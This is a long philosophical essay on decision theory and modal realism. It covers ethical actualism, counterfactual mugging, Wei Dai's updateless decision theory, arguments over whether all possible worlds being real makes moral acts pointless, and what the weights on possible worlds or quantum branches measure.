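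### Adding what would have happened

In the standard formula, each world w has a value V(w). Bradley and Stefánsson instead assign values to combinations of worlds. The simplest combination is a pair ⟨w, w′⟩, where w is the actual world and w′ is the world that would have been actual if some condition had held. With several conditions, the combination contains w and one further world for each condition.

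Suppose, for illustration, that giving the kidney to either patient is worth 10, plus another 2 if the other patient would have got it had the coin landed the other way.

| What happens | What would have happened otherwise | Value if fairness counts | Value if only what happens counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, Bob gets the kidney | On tails, Ann would have got it | 12 | 10 |
| Tails, Ann gets the kidney | On heads, Bob would have got it | 12 | 10 |
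| Heads, Bob gets the kidney | On tails, Bob would have got it | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, Ann gets the kidney | On heads, Ann would have got it | 10 | 10 |

A fair toss leads to one of the first two rows, so it is worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 12 = 12. Giving the kidney to Bob regardless of the coin is worth 10, and so is giving it to Ann. The preference for a lottery now follows from an ordinary weighted average. Deriving it this way was impossible before only because the first and third rows had to have the same value.

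Bradley and Stefánsson call the assumption that only what actually occurs matters "ethical actualism". In its simplest form, it means that the value of ⟨w, w′⟩ equals the value of w, as in the last column. Despite its name, it is a claim about value, not about which worlds exist.

Bradley and Stefánsson show that Samuelson's remark about the coin, which people often treat as a defence of separability, supports ethical actualism. They also show that neither assumption implies the other. Suppose a doctor thinks it good that Bob would have got the kidney on tails, even when the coin has landed heads. Suppose she also thinks it equally good whoever gets the kidney on heads. She rejects ethical actualism, but her preferences are separable, because what happens if the coin lands one way does not change how she ranks the results if it lands the other way.

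The other assumption can also fail on its own, because facts about what would have happened can carry information about what did happen. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes. Nadia picks one, and before she opens it someone tells her that the other would have won. Even if she cares only about what actually happens, this is bad news, because it means her box is empty.

Their main result gives the conditions under which an agent's values take the expected utility form. Let X be something that is the case, and let Y be what would have been the case under some condition that X rules out. If whatever holds under a condition that is actually met is simply what is actual, then the agent maximises expected utility exactly when, for every such X and Y,

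value of (X and Y) = value of X, and

probability of (X and Y) = probability of X × probability of Y.

The first line is a strong form of ethical actualism. The second requires that the facts give the agent no information about what would have happened under conditions that did not hold. This is implausible as a requirement of rationality, because if Nadia opens one of the boxes and finds it empty, she can be sure that the other would have had the prize. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore doubt that rational people have to maximise expected utility. They keep the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's more permissive theory, in which a proposition's value is an average over the worlds where it is true, and extend it to cover what would have happened.

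A defender of the standard theory can object that the boxes are no problem if one sets up the decision properly. In Savage's framework, the states are "the prize is on the left" and "the prize is on the right", and neither depends on which box Nadia opens. Bradley and Stefánsson expect this kind of objection and answer that, even when restricted to carefully described problems, the theory cannot deal with anyone for whom the value of what happens depends on what would have happened. That answer is convincing for the kidney example. I think the box example is a weaker objection to the theory, since it mostly shows that the formula fails for some ways of dividing up the possibilities.

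### Writing regret and fairness into the outcome

An easier way to save expected utility theory is to describe the outcomes more fully. Broome argued that if fairness matters, "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney because the hospital picked her" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. This preserves ethical actualism, because the description of what happened now includes anything that matters about what might have been.

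Regret is harder to handle this way. Suppose that $1 million is worth 1 to Nadia, $5 million is worth 1.2 and getting nothing is worth 0, and that regret at having turned down a certain $1 million lowers the value of an outcome by 2. L1 is then worth 0.89 + 0.12 − 0.02 = 0.99, and L2 is worth 1. L3 is worth 0.12 and L4 is worth 0.11. She therefore prefers L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, as many people do.

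But if she takes L3 and sees that she has drawn ticket 1, she will know that L4 would have paid her $1 million. If this hurts just as much, L3 is worth only 0.10, and she should take L4. Changing the size of the regret does not help, because with these utilities it would have to lower her utility by more than 1 to make L1 better than L2, and by less than 1 to keep L3 better than L4. Regret therefore explains Allais's preferences only if turning down a certainty hurts more than turning down a gamble that would have won, or if Nadia never learns which ticket she drew. In Bradley and Stefánsson's model of the preference, winning nothing is worse because the rejected option would have guaranteed a prize.

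*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* cites an argument by Weber (1998) that regret and disappointment cannot remove the conflict with separability. It adds that someone could have Allais's preferences while caring only about the money in the outcomes. Such a person would have no regret to include in the description of the outcomes, and is not obviously irrational.

Redescribing outcomes also threatens to empty the theory of content, because with enough detail in the outcomes it can accommodate any set of choices. Suppose Nadia chooses an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear and a pear over an apple. Her choices look inconsistent, but the inconsistency disappears if "an apple when I could have had an orange" is a different outcome from "an apple when I could have had a pear". Hammond's requirement has the same problem, because the mother satisfies it if "my son had a fair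 chance" is part of the result that lies ahead of her. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that she then meets the requirement formally, but suspect that she still violates the idea behind it.

Broome's solution is to distinguish two outcomes only when it is rational to care about the difference between them. This excludes the fruit, but somebody must decide which differences it is rational to care about before we can use the theory to judge anyone's choices. Bradley and Stefánsson object that calling an outcome "fair" does not explain what makes it fair. They instead derive both regret and fairness from a relation between what happens and what would have happened, while still requiring people's preferences to satisfy Jeffrey's axioms.

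That is more informative than a label, but the axioms rule out little. Nadia could satisfy them while enjoying her breakfast more because a stranger's coin would have landed heads. Bradley and Stefánsson admit that their explanation is partial. It does not show why a lost chance has moral value or why people care about what could have been. Anyone who wants to exclude strange preferences needs a view about what is worth caring about, whichever notation they use.

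### The mother and the mugger

Their notation can also describe someone who pays Omega in counterfactual mugging, because the value she puts on the tails world depends on what she would have won on heads. Like the mother, she rejects ethical actualism, but the two want different things.

The mother cares about the children in front of her. She wants her son, who has no treat, to have had a fair chance of getting one. Whether he had that chance is a fact about the actual world, although describing it means mentioning something that did not happen. If she later found out that the coin had the same face on both sides, she would think that she had treated her actual son unfairly. Making him happier in a world where he won the toss is not her reason for giving the treat to her daughter.

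Someone who pays Omega on the preference view acts for the sake of what happens in the heads world, so she loses her reason to pay if she gives that world no weight. The mother, by contrast, can give no weight to the world where her son won and still value having tossed the coin. Someone who holds the actual-world view can therefore refuse both to pay Omega and to toss the coin again.

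## If every possible world is real, should an agent care about all of them?

The case for the existence view rests on comparing other worlds to distant places. Suppose Nadia and a stranger wake up in identical locked rooms, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. Neither knows which room they are in, and Nadia hopes that somebody will let them both out. Then she sees through a gap in the shutters that she is in Leeds. She has learned where she is, but nothing about whether there is a prisoner in Lyon, and it would be odd if learning this made her stop caring about that person.

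If "actual" works like "here", as Lewis thought, then Nadia learns which world she is in when she sees a coin land tails. A woman in another world was exactly like her until the toss, but sees heads. Nadia's discovery doesn't change who exists or what happens to them. If she cared about the other woman because that woman is real, the discovery gives her no reason to stop.

People stop thinking about those they find they cannot help, and this can look like updating. If Nadia has no way of reaching Lyon, she leaves the other prisoner out of her plans, but she still cares, and her concern would affect her choices again if she found a telephone. If evidential or functional dependence counts, Omega's prediction gives Nadia a way to help the woman who sees heads.

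The argument assumes that people in other worlds exist, which Adams denied. It also assumes that sharing a world with someone is no better a reason to care about them than sharing a city is, and Lewis denied that.

### A program that cares about all of mathematics

Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, his first post on UDT, describes an agent that never stops taking the other worlds into account. The agent is a program, S, that receives an input X, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns an output Y. It chooses Y by working out what would follow from each output it could return on X. If S returns Y on X, any larger program that runs S on X as a step will continue from that step with Y. So will any program that replaces S with a different routine that logically must give the same output.

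Dai treats a physical universe as a larger program of this kind. An agent that doesn't know which program its universe is needs preferences about all the candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. It returns the output Y with the highest

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) × U(E₁, E₂, …)

E₁ is a full history of what happens when P₁ runs, and the other E's are the histories of the other programs. P_Y is the probability the agent gives to a combination of histories if S returns Y, and U is how much the agent values that combination. If the agent's preferences about one program never depend on what happens in another, it can value each program's history separately and multiply each value by a fixed weight, as Nadia did when she compared policies.

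The weights stay the same whatever the input. The agent can ignore programs whose histories do not depend on its output, because they add the same amount to the value of every option, but it never sets their probability to zero. In many situations, it still behaves as if it had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls, where the agent gives a probability of red before each draw and scores more for better forecasts. It chooses the outputs that score best on average over all the orders in which the balls could be drawn. This gives 1/2 for the first draw, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, and an agent that updated on each ball would give the same probabilities.

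Omega's game is different. Dai writes it as a short program. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is better than refusing by $4,950, the same amount as in Nadia's calculation, so the agent pays.

Dai's default list of programs includes every possible program. The physicist Max Tegmark has described a "Level IV" multiverse, in which every structure that exists mathematically also exists physically. Dai's agent would have preferences over all of these structures, and would try to improve the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Someone who holds the existence view can use only one of Dai's reasons for this default, which is that all the structures may really exist.

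In a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Dai recalled that his post had been explicit about its metaphysical assumptions. A reply agreed, and added that being updateless about ordinary facts, such as how a coin landed, "fits very well with Platonism or Modal Realism". (Platonism is the view that mathematical objects exist whether or not anyone thinks about them.)

### Why save anyone if the total is fixed?

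Adams's moral objection challenges this way of caring. Suppose Nadia passes a pond where a child is drowning. She can easily wade in and save the child, or she can keep her clothes dry. If Lewis is right, there is another world with the same history up to this moment where her counterpart makes the other choice, so one child lives and one drowns whatever Nadia does. Adams asked what can be wrong with causing an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway. He thought our strong disapproval of such acts reflects a belief that the actual world is special in an absolute sense, and not only in relation to us.

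Lewis accepted that the total good across all the worlds is the same whatever anyone does. It could not have been different, so he thought it futile to want it to be. But he denied that this matters to most people's morality. In passages that Pruss quotes in a 2001 dissertation on possible worlds, Lewis says that a virtuous person does not want to be "a causal source of evil", and that evils in other worlds are "neither here nor there". She cares about what happens to herself and to others in her world, and about how it depends causally on what she does. Lewis thought this even clearer for people who see morality as rules and duties, or as obedience to God. He saw a problem only for an "especially pure sort" of utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good no matter where it occurs or who receives it.

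Defenders of the existence view cannot give this reply. Someone who pays Omega because the heads world is real thinks a benefit counts even when the woman who receives it is in another world. If evils in other worlds are irrelevant to her choice, then so is the $10,000. She may recognise duties that a pure utilitarian would not. But insofar as she cares about good wherever it occurs, she has no reason to wade in, because the total across all worlds is fixed.

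Pruss defends Lewis against one version of the objection, which he credits to Richard Gale. If Nadia refrains from murdering a man, her counterpart will murder his counterpart, so Nadia could say that she would be sacrificing her own good character to preserve her counterpart's by committing the murder. Pruss answers with a case set in a single world. A tyrant orders a prisoner to kill a fellow captive or die. If the prisoner refuses, the tyrant will make the same offer to 999 others until one of them agrees. Someone else will almost certainly do the killing if the prisoner refuses, yet many people think the prisoner should refuse. So the idea that people must avoid doing wrong, even if someone else will then do it, does not depend on Lewis's worlds.

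Pruss's own objection is that people also have good reasons that concern only the result. In his example, a stranger plans to give $1,000 to a charity that would save five lives with it, and you know of another that would save ten. The stranger hates numbers but will follow any suggestion. The natural reason to speak up is that five more people will live. On Lewis's view, there are infinitely many worlds in which the money goes to each charity, so speaking up makes no difference to the total number of lives saved across all worlds. Lewis could count only the lives in our own world, but Pruss thinks that strangers in similar need matter equally wherever they exist. Lewis can reject that claim because he already gives priority to his own world, but a supporter of the existence view has to accept something close to it.

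Andrew Beedle argued that we discover which of Lewis's worlds we live in and never choose it. Pruss thinks this does not follow, because a choice can make it true that one lives in a particular world, much as American voters in 1992 made it true that Hillary Rodham had married the 42nd president in 1975. This reply helps someone who cares which world is hers, but not someone who cares equally about the people in all of them.

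### Heller's drowning children and Cresswell's reply

Mark Heller turned Adams's question into an argument against modal realism in 2003. Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, quotes his central example. Roz can easily save a drowning child on Earth, and Lisa can easily save another on a distant planet. Nobody else can help either child. The two women are in identical physical and mental states before they choose, and each choice begins with the spin of an electron in the woman's brain. By a law of nature, the two electrons always end up with opposite spins, so exactly one of the women will save a child. Heller thinks that Roz may then have no clear duty to save the child in front of her, and that modal realism puts everyone in her position. Since people plainly have a duty to save children they can easily save, he concludes that modal realism is false.

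Lewis would try to reply that Roz has no causal influence on Lisa. Heller does not think this matters. If one child's rescue makes the other's death inevitable, he sees no reason to ask how.

Cresswell finds it bizarre that a theory of possibility should have any moral implications. He adopts Fred Feldman's account of duty, on which a person ought to do something if some world open to her where she does it is better than any where she does not. Some world where Nadia saves the child is better than any where she lets it drown, so she ought to save it. The account works the same way whether worlds are universes or sets of propositions. But it assumes that she should aim for the best world she can get. Someone who wants the best total across all worlds could agree about which worlds are better and still ask why Nadia should aim at a good one for herself when the others exist too.

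Cresswell has a stronger argument. When modal realists say that something happens in another world, they are analysing the claim that it is possible. If they mean nothing more, then "if Nadia doesn't save the child, her counterpart will" means only that Nadia could have saved the child, which is why she is to blame if she doesn't. If they mean more, so that the counterpart is a further person in some remote part of actuality, then their view is no longer modal realism, because Lewis's worlds exist necessarily, whereas what exists in remote parts of actuality might have been otherwise. Cresswell agrees with nearly everything Heller says about people in remote parts of actuality, but denies that it applies to Lewis.

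This reply protects morality but undermines the existence view. If "a heads world exists" means only that the coin could have landed heads, then anyone who accepts that possibility already agrees that such a world exists, and its existence is no extra reason to care about it. The existence view requires metaphysics to bear on ethics. Miller thinks it can, since on her account the same ethical theory can recommend different acts when combined with different views of what the world is like.

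Cresswell adds that actualists are hardly better off. Suppose it is dry, and we say that if it were raining, Nadia ought to bring in her neighbour's washing. For an actualist, every rainy world is abstract. If Nadia leaves the washing out in one of them, there is another, just as real, where someone brings it in. By Adams's reasoning, she would have no duty in any rainy world, so our claim about her duty would be false. An actualist will answer that if it were raining, the rainy world would be the concrete one. Cresswell thinks actualists who say this concede the point, because they are using "concrete" as Lewis used "actual", for whichever world one is talking about.

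### The modal realist's Newcomb problem

Lewis, Adams and Heller all accept that Nadia's act makes no difference to the total. Hill disputes this in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem* (2022). He compares Nadia's counterpart to the predictor's model of the agent in Newcomb's problem, except that the counterpart does the opposite of what Nadia does, while the model does the same as the agent. Nadia can infer what her counterpart does from her own choice, but she can't causally influence it.

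| | Counterpart saves | Counterpart lets the child die |
|---|---|---|
| **Nadia saves** | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| **Nadia lets the child die** | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

Whatever her counterpart does, one more child lives if Nadia saves. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, with lives in place of money. Let p be her probability that the counterpart saves. If Nadia follows CDT, p is the same for both acts, so she expects 1 + p rescues if she saves and p if she does not. If she instead treats her act as evidence of what her counterpart does, p is 0 if she saves and 1 if she does not, so she expects exactly one rescue either way. Whether modal realism leads to indifference therefore depends on how one answers Newcomb's problem.

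Hill imagines an opponent who argues that wrongdoers make the totality of worlds no worse than anyone else does, because they have counterparts who do right. One-boxers in Newcomb's problem make the same kind of point when they ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Lewis had replied that the riches were reserved for the irrational and that he never had the chance to get them. On Hill's proposal, Lewis could add that well-behaved counterparts are reserved for people who behave badly. Hill also uses the parallel against Heller, whose claim that only inevitability matters resembles Leslie's reason for taking one box.

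Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem, so his conclusion is conditional. He calls two-boxing the dominant view, but its lead is modest. In a 2020 survey cited in the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem*, 39.0% of professional philosophers took both boxes and 31.2% took one. Lewis took both, so he could have given Hill's reply, and Hill thinks Lewis overlooked it. Its advantage over the reply Lewis gave is that a person can use it and still care equally about everyone in every world.

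Hill also has to show that if Nadia were to save the child, no child anywhere would die who would otherwise have lived. The usual test is to consider the closest worlds where she saves the child, but this conditional is about all the worlds together, and no possible world contains all of them. Hill therefore takes the unusual step of adding impossible worlds. Following Barak Krakauer, he builds them from sets of propositions that need not be consistent or complete. Some of these impossible worlds represent the whole collection of worlds as different from how it is.

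Hill then asks which of these worlds are closest. In some, Nadia's act changes what her counterpart does. That would take either a causal link between worlds, which is a contradiction because worlds are causally isolated by definition, or an unexplained necessary connection between two separate people, which Lewis's metaphysics forbids. In others, the counterpart acts as she would have anyway, which requires neither. Krakauer ranks breaches of logic as the most serious and breaches of metaphysical law next, so the worlds where the counterpart's act stays the same are closer. Hill concludes that the conditional is true.

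This ranking seems to overlook another part of modal realism, the claim that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. Suppose Nadia in fact walks on and her counterpart saves the child, and that theirs are the only two worlds with this history. If Nadia had saved the child and her counterpart still had too, walking on would have been possible but would have happened in neither world. That collection of worlds breaks a metaphysical law as central to Lewis's theory as the ban on necessary connections. Hill could avoid this problem if each possibility occurs in many worlds that are exactly alike, so that someone else still walks on. There might then be infinitely many rescues whatever Nadia does, and one more would not increase the total, but Hill could still say that a child is better off and nobody is worse off.

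Pruss judges a similar conditional differently. He imagines a world with only one free choice, whether to send an email that would save an innocent prisoner, Smith. Just one other world matches it up to that choice. If the email is sent, it seems true that if the sender had not sent it, his counterpart in the other world would have, and Smith's counterpart would have lived. Pruss points out that Lewis analyzes causation in terms of such conditionals, so someone who does not send the email causes a prisoner in the other world to live. Lewis's appeal to what we cause would then give no reason to send it.

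But "the other matching world" refers to a different world depending on what the sender does. If Nadia sits in the left of two chairs, the other chair is the right one. If she had sat in the right one, the other chair would have been the left one, though neither chair would have moved. In the same way, the conditional can be true without any particular prisoner's fate being different. As Pruss recognises, though, if we keep every particular person's fate the same, sending the email doesn't change anything either. To make the act matter, we have to suppose that one person acts differently while the rest of the collection stays as it is, and Hill uses impossible worlds to represent this.

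Even if Hill is right, his argument does not save the existence view. Lewis's worlds have no effects on one another, so a causal decision theorist who cares about everyone in all of them acts exactly as she would if she cared only about people in her own world. Either way, she saves the child and keeps her $100 when Omega asks for it.

### Can an updateless realist escape?

An updateless agent who takes functional dependence into account pays Omega, so other worlds matter to her decision. Whether she also saves the child depends on how her choice relates to her counterpart's.

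Hill and Heller assume that the counterpart does the opposite. *Another attempt to explain UDT* assumes nearly the reverse, telling the agent, "You're all your copies at once." *Simplificational Causal Decision Theory* (2020) quotes a fuller description, in which the agent finds every copy of itself that faces the same decision, anywhere in the multiverse, and picks the choice that logically implies the highest total utility, with each universe's utility multiplied by its weight. If Nadia's decision procedure outputs "save" for a given input, it does so wherever it receives that input, so there is a rescue at every pond where the procedure is running, rather than one rescue and one death.

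Heller's example does not fit this picture, because Roz and Lisa are in identical states before they choose, yet only one of them saves a child. A procedure that always gives the same output for the same input could not produce both choices, so the electrons must determine which of them does. An updateless agent can agree with Heller that exactly one child lives in his example whatever Roz's procedure is, but deny that choices are normally like this.

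Some people who resemble Nadia will still walk past the pond. Many of them have different values or see something different, so their choices do not depend on her procedure. They exist whatever she chooses, so she can leave them out of the comparison. The difficult cases are people who are exactly like her up to the moment of choice and run the same procedure, but whose bodies then do the opposite of what it outputs. Lewis thought that anything can follow anything, so he has to accept that such worlds exist.

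Suppose that the worlds in which Nadia's body obeys her procedure have a total weight of r, and those in which it slips and does the opposite have a weight of 1 − r. If the procedure outputs "save", the rescues have a weight of r. If it outputs "walk on", they have a weight of 1 − r. The difference is

r − (1 − r) = 2r − 1.

When r is 0.9, outputting "save" is better by 0.8 of a child's life, but when r is 0.5, it makes no difference. So having one procedure in many places is not enough to avoid indifference. The worlds with slips must also weigh less than the worlds in which everything goes normally.

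The weights that the quoted description proposes would have this result. They come from the Solomonoff prior, which roughly halves a universe's weight for each extra binary digit in the shortest program that can generate it. A program for a universe where Nadia's body slips at one particular pond has to specify where and when the exception occurs. If that takes 20 more digits, the slip gets about a millionth of the weight of the normal course of events, and r is very close to 1.

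The same weights help with a problem that comes from Dai's own account. He counts a program as depending on S if its behaviour follows logically from what S outputs. One such program runs Nadia's procedure and then does the reverse, and it would save a child only if she did not. If the instruction to reverse the output takes ten digits, this program gets about a thousandth of the weight of the original. (How many digits an instruction takes depends on the programming language, and somebody could design one in which the reversed procedure is the shorter of the two.)

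So the updateless realist has a reason to save the child, but only because of the weights. The same is true of paying Omega, since heads worlds with the prize and heads worlds without it exist whatever Nadia does. If slips and mistaken predictions weigh as much as the normal cases, her policy does not change any total. The table shows what follows for someone who gives no special priority to the people in her own world.

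| Dependence and weights | Drowning child | Omega's request |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, whatever the weights | Save | Refuse |
| Functional, slips and errors weigh as much as normal cases | No difference | No difference |
| Functional, slips and errors weigh very little | Save | Pay |

However, the existence view gives no basis for unequal weights. On that view, excluded worlds count because they are real, and on Lewis's theory all worlds are equally real. A child who drowns because a rescuer's body slipped is as real as any other. To give that child a millionth of the weight, the realist has to say either that some worlds are less real than others, which Lewis rejected, or that she cares less about some real people because their universe takes longer to describe. The second option relies on a preference that the worlds' reality does not explain. She could have the same preference under the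 preference view without believing in the worlds. So the weights can't simply measure whether a world exists, though what they do measure is a further question.

This approach has two other drawbacks. Like Fiona in front of the full box, and like Hill, the agent has to reason about an impossibility when she compares outputs. She must also accept that one person's choice can logically settle another's. Pruss thinks free choices cannot be linked in this way, at least when we describe them properly, and he uses this against Lewis. Anyone who agrees with him will object in the same way to a procedure that determines the choices of all its copies at once.

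The existence view does better if fewer worlds are real. Suppose that Omega predicts perfectly and that reality contains just two universes, one in which its coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. If Nadia's procedure pays, the people in those universes end up with $9,900 more in total than if it refuses, and there is no other universe in which the opposite happens and cancels the gain. The same holds for quantum branches, provided that the branches in which Nadia slips or Omega is wrong have little physical weight. Modal realism gives an agent the most people to care about, but because it includes every possibility, it also makes it hardest to explain how caring about all of them could change what anyone should do.

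## What do the weights on possible worlds measure, and must the worlds exist?

A realist who counts functional dependence saves the drowning child and pays Omega only if worlds with slips and mistaken predictions have very little weight, so she needs an account of what the weights are. Nadia's 0.6 for rain looked like an ordinary degree of belief. But an updateless agent who is certain that the coin landed tails still gives the heads world a weight of 0.5, so this weight isn't how strongly she now believes that the coin landed heads.

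Wei Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* lists four things the weights might measure. The last column of the table shows how each applies to the heads world in counterfactual mugging.

| What a weight measures | Which worlds are real | Weight of the heads world once Nadia sees tails |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about which world is real | Only one | 0 |
| Belief about which real world she is in | All of them | 0 |
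| How real the world is | Some more than others | The same as before |
| How much she cares about the world | All of them | Depends on whether she still cares |

If the weights are beliefs, Nadia can still choose using the beliefs she held before the toss, but she has to explain why a belief she has given up should guide her. The explanation is easier if the weights measure how real each world is or how much she cares about it, because seeing tails doesn't make the heads world less real and need not make her care less about what happens there.

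### Dai's objection from arbitrariness

An agent's starting weights should reflect total ignorance, since it has not observed anything yet. Dai objects that any particular set of weights contains information the agent could not have acquired.

Suppose that only one world is real and that the weights are beliefs about which one it is. Dai finds it arbitrary that this world should be real rather than another. People would also be very lucky to exist, since most possible worlds contain no life. And an agent that knows nothing about what made one world real has no basis for thinking any world more likely to be the real one than the others.

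If all the worlds are real, it isn't luck that we live in a world with life, because some worlds contain life and living things can only find themselves in those. But before an agent has looked around, it has no reason to think it is in one world more than another. That suggests equal weights, which are impossible if the list of worlds is endless. The weights must add up to one, but the total is infinite if each world gets the same positive number and zero if each gets zero.

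On the view that some worlds are more real than others, a weight measures how much "reality fluid" a world has. Dai makes the same complaint about this view, that the agent knows nothing about how the fluid was distributed and so cannot say which worlds got more.

The usual remedy is to weight worlds by simplicity, as the Solomonoff prior does when it halves a world's weight for each extra binary digit in its program. Dai replies that a program's length depends on the computer imagined to run it, so the choice of computer is information that an ignorant agent should not have. If it takes 20 binary digits to make one computer imitate another, a world's weight can differ by a factor of about a million depending on which one is used. Enough evidence will outweigh that difference, but an agent may have to act before it has enough.

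Explaining good starting weights by evolution raises the same problem again. Dai allows that evolution may have built useful information into human genes. But if people can trust what they inherited, that must be because evolution worked roughly like a process of updating on past environments, and such a process needs starting weights too.

If weights measure care, they are still arbitrary, but Dai thinks this may matter less because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. Nadia, for example, isn't expected to derive her taste for hummus from a state of total ignorance. This is his main reason for leaning towards the care reading. He adds that the reading fits well with the idea that ordinary updating is only an approximation to UDT. He also mentions a less flattering view, that the care reading adds another hard problem to the existing ones about values, and that it may never be solved.

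The argument is not very strong. A reading that allows arbitrary weights is more comfortable than one that doesn't, but that is no evidence that it is correct. People also don't treat every starting weight as a matter of taste. If a friend told Nadia there was a 50% chance of a dragon in the next room, she would think he was mistaken.

Equal concern can produce simplicity weights. Imagine a computer that reads its program from an endless tape of zeros and ones, and suppose Nadia cares equally about every tape. A three-digit program begins one tape in eight, while a ten-digit program begins only one in 1,024. Simpler worlds have shorter programs, so more of the tapes produce them, and they get more of her concern even though she favours nobody. This would give a realist the unequal weights she needed to save the child. But it treats tapes equally instead of worlds, and the weights would still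 depend on the choice of computer.

### Why choices do not reveal what the weights are

We can't tell from Nadia's choices whether her weights are beliefs or degrees of care, because expected utility multiplies each weight by a value and only the product affects her choice. Her $4 ticket was worth 0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 2. Suppose instead that she gives rain and dry weather 0.5 each, but winning is worth 7.2 to her and losing is worth −3.2. The ticket is then worth 0.5 × 7.2 − 0.5 × 3.2, which is also 2. In general, multiplying a world's weight by any positive number and dividing its value by the same number doesn't change any choice.

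The same difficulty affects the common definition of a probability as the odds at which a person would bet either way. Nadia might think hyperinflation quite likely and still prefer a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't happen to a bet that pays ten dollars if it does, because ten dollars would then buy almost nothing. She could avoid this problem by betting in chocolate instead of dollars. But suppose researchers put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability p, settled by a separate random draw. At what p is she indifferent?

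If two chocolates are twice as good as one, then:

Betting on heads = ½ × 1

Taking the draw = ½ × p + ½ × 2p

These are equal when p is 1/3. But Nadia may think that repeating exactly the same experience, after forgetting it, adds nothing. Then she cares only whether she eats a chocolate at least once, so taking the draw is worth ½ × p + ½ × (1 − (1 − p)²), and she is indifferent when p is about 0.38. Her evidence about the coin is the same in both cases, and the "probability" changed because she changed her mind about the value of repeated experiences.

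One response is to use probabilities only for questions like rain and inflation, where such complications rarely arise. For questions about copies of oneself or whole universes, an agent would ask only which act leads to better results by its own values. This is sensible advice about the chocolate, but an agent with many worlds to consider still has to decide how much a good result in one counts against a bad result in another, and doing so amounts to assigning weights to those worlds.

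### Caring about the branches of one universe

On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, physics supplies a weight for each branch, its squared amplitude. In ordinary quantum mechanics, squared amplitudes are the probabilities of the results, a principle called the Born rule. But if all the results occur, it is unclear what the squared amplitudes could be probabilities of.

Greaves (2003) argues in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* that the weights are the degrees to which a rational agent cares about its future selves. In her example, Alice is about to measure whether a particle's spin is up or down, and knows that one of her successors will see "up" and another will see "down". Some philosophers had argued that Alice should still feel uncertain about which of them she will become. Greaves replies that there is no such fact for Alice to be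 uncertain about.

Alice still has decisions to make. Suppose that if she signs a form, someone will force-feed her spin-up successor olives, which she hates, and give her spin-down successor chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. She has to weigh these actual futures against each other as she would weigh possible futures in an ordinary gamble, and Greaves thinks decision theory applies just as well.

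Suppose the spin-down branch has weight 0.8 and the spin-up branch 0.2, and Alice values chocolate at 1 and olives at −3. If she cares about her successors in proportion to their weights, signing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so she signs. But the successors are equally real, which seems a good reason to care about them equally. If she does, signing is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1, so she refuses.

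Greaves calls equal care Egalitarianism. Oddly, it can make Alice's decision depend on how the measuring device works. If the device has a further step that splits the spin-down result into four branches, she has four successors with chocolate and one with olives. Averaged over the five, signing is worth (4 × 1 − 3) / 5 = 0.2, so now she signs. Greaves thinks a person could care about how many successors she has, so she does not take this to refute Egalitarianism. She objects instead that the number of branches isn't well defined. The physics only roughly fixes where one branch ends and another begins, and a slightly different division can change the count enormously while hardly affecting the total weight of each result.

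The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace had tried to prove from axioms of decision theory that Alice should care in proportion to weight. Greaves points out that their proof assumes a rational agent is indifferent to how a measurement is made, which an Egalitarian will deny. She thinks one can accept the rule without a proof, much as people accept that it is rational to care about their own future without being able to say why. Someone who ignored the weights would be consistent, but Greaves thinks they would still be irrational.

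So Greaves's version of care is less arbitrary than Dai's, because it follows a physical quantity and Alice is not free to choose another. No law of physics covers all possible worlds, so no such quantity is available for the weights that trouble Dai. Greaves also rejects degrees of reality. She holds that a successor in a low-weight branch is as real as any other, though she is willing to say that there is "less of" that successor. It is hard to see how this differs from reality fluid, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

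Her account also shows that one can treat weights as care and still update. Before the measurement, Alice cares about both successors because both will be continuations of her. Afterwards, the Alice who saw "up" and the Alice who saw "down" are not continuations of each other, so neither has this reason to make sacrifices for the other. If an Omega asked one of them to pay for the other's benefit, she could refuse. The care reading therefore allows excluded worlds to keep their weight, but only if the agent has a reason to care about them that still holds after the observation.

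### Concern for worlds that do not exist

On Dai's care reading, all the worlds are real. The preference view does not require this, so Nadia's calculation is the same whether or not a given world exists.

A thought experiment makes this seem natural. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Suppose researchers run it until they find a civilisation of creatures, one of whom is about to build a weapon that could destroy them all. Nadia hopes the creatures survive. Then the researchers cancel the project. The rules and the starting pattern still determine what would come next, and she can go on hoping that it is something good. If she then learns that the story was a hoax and nobody ever ran the simulation, she may still have that hope, because it was about what follows from the rules.

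Nadia might also care more about worlds with simple rules than about worlds with complicated ones. She would then make the same choices as someone who thought the simple worlds were more likely to exist. For example, she would prepare for the sun to rise tomorrow, because she cares less about worlds where it has always risen and suddenly stops, which need an extra rule.

A critic can object that if no world is more real or more probable than another, it seems an enormous coincidence that people find themselves in such an orderly one. A defender will answer that a coincidence has to be improbable by some measure, and that she doesn't think there is one. This answer is consistent, but it leaves out what expecting something is like. When Nadia's hand is about to touch a hot stove, she not only gives priority to worlds where it burns her but also expects it to hurt.

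It also matters to most people whether a simulation runs. If a computer were simulating creatures in agony, Nadia would want to switch it off, even though their suffering follows from the rules either way. The defender can say that running the simulation puts the creatures in our world as well as their own, and that switching it off helps the ones in our world. That gives Nadia a reason to act, but the reason is weaker the more she cares about the creatures as pure mathematics, since she can do nothing about those.

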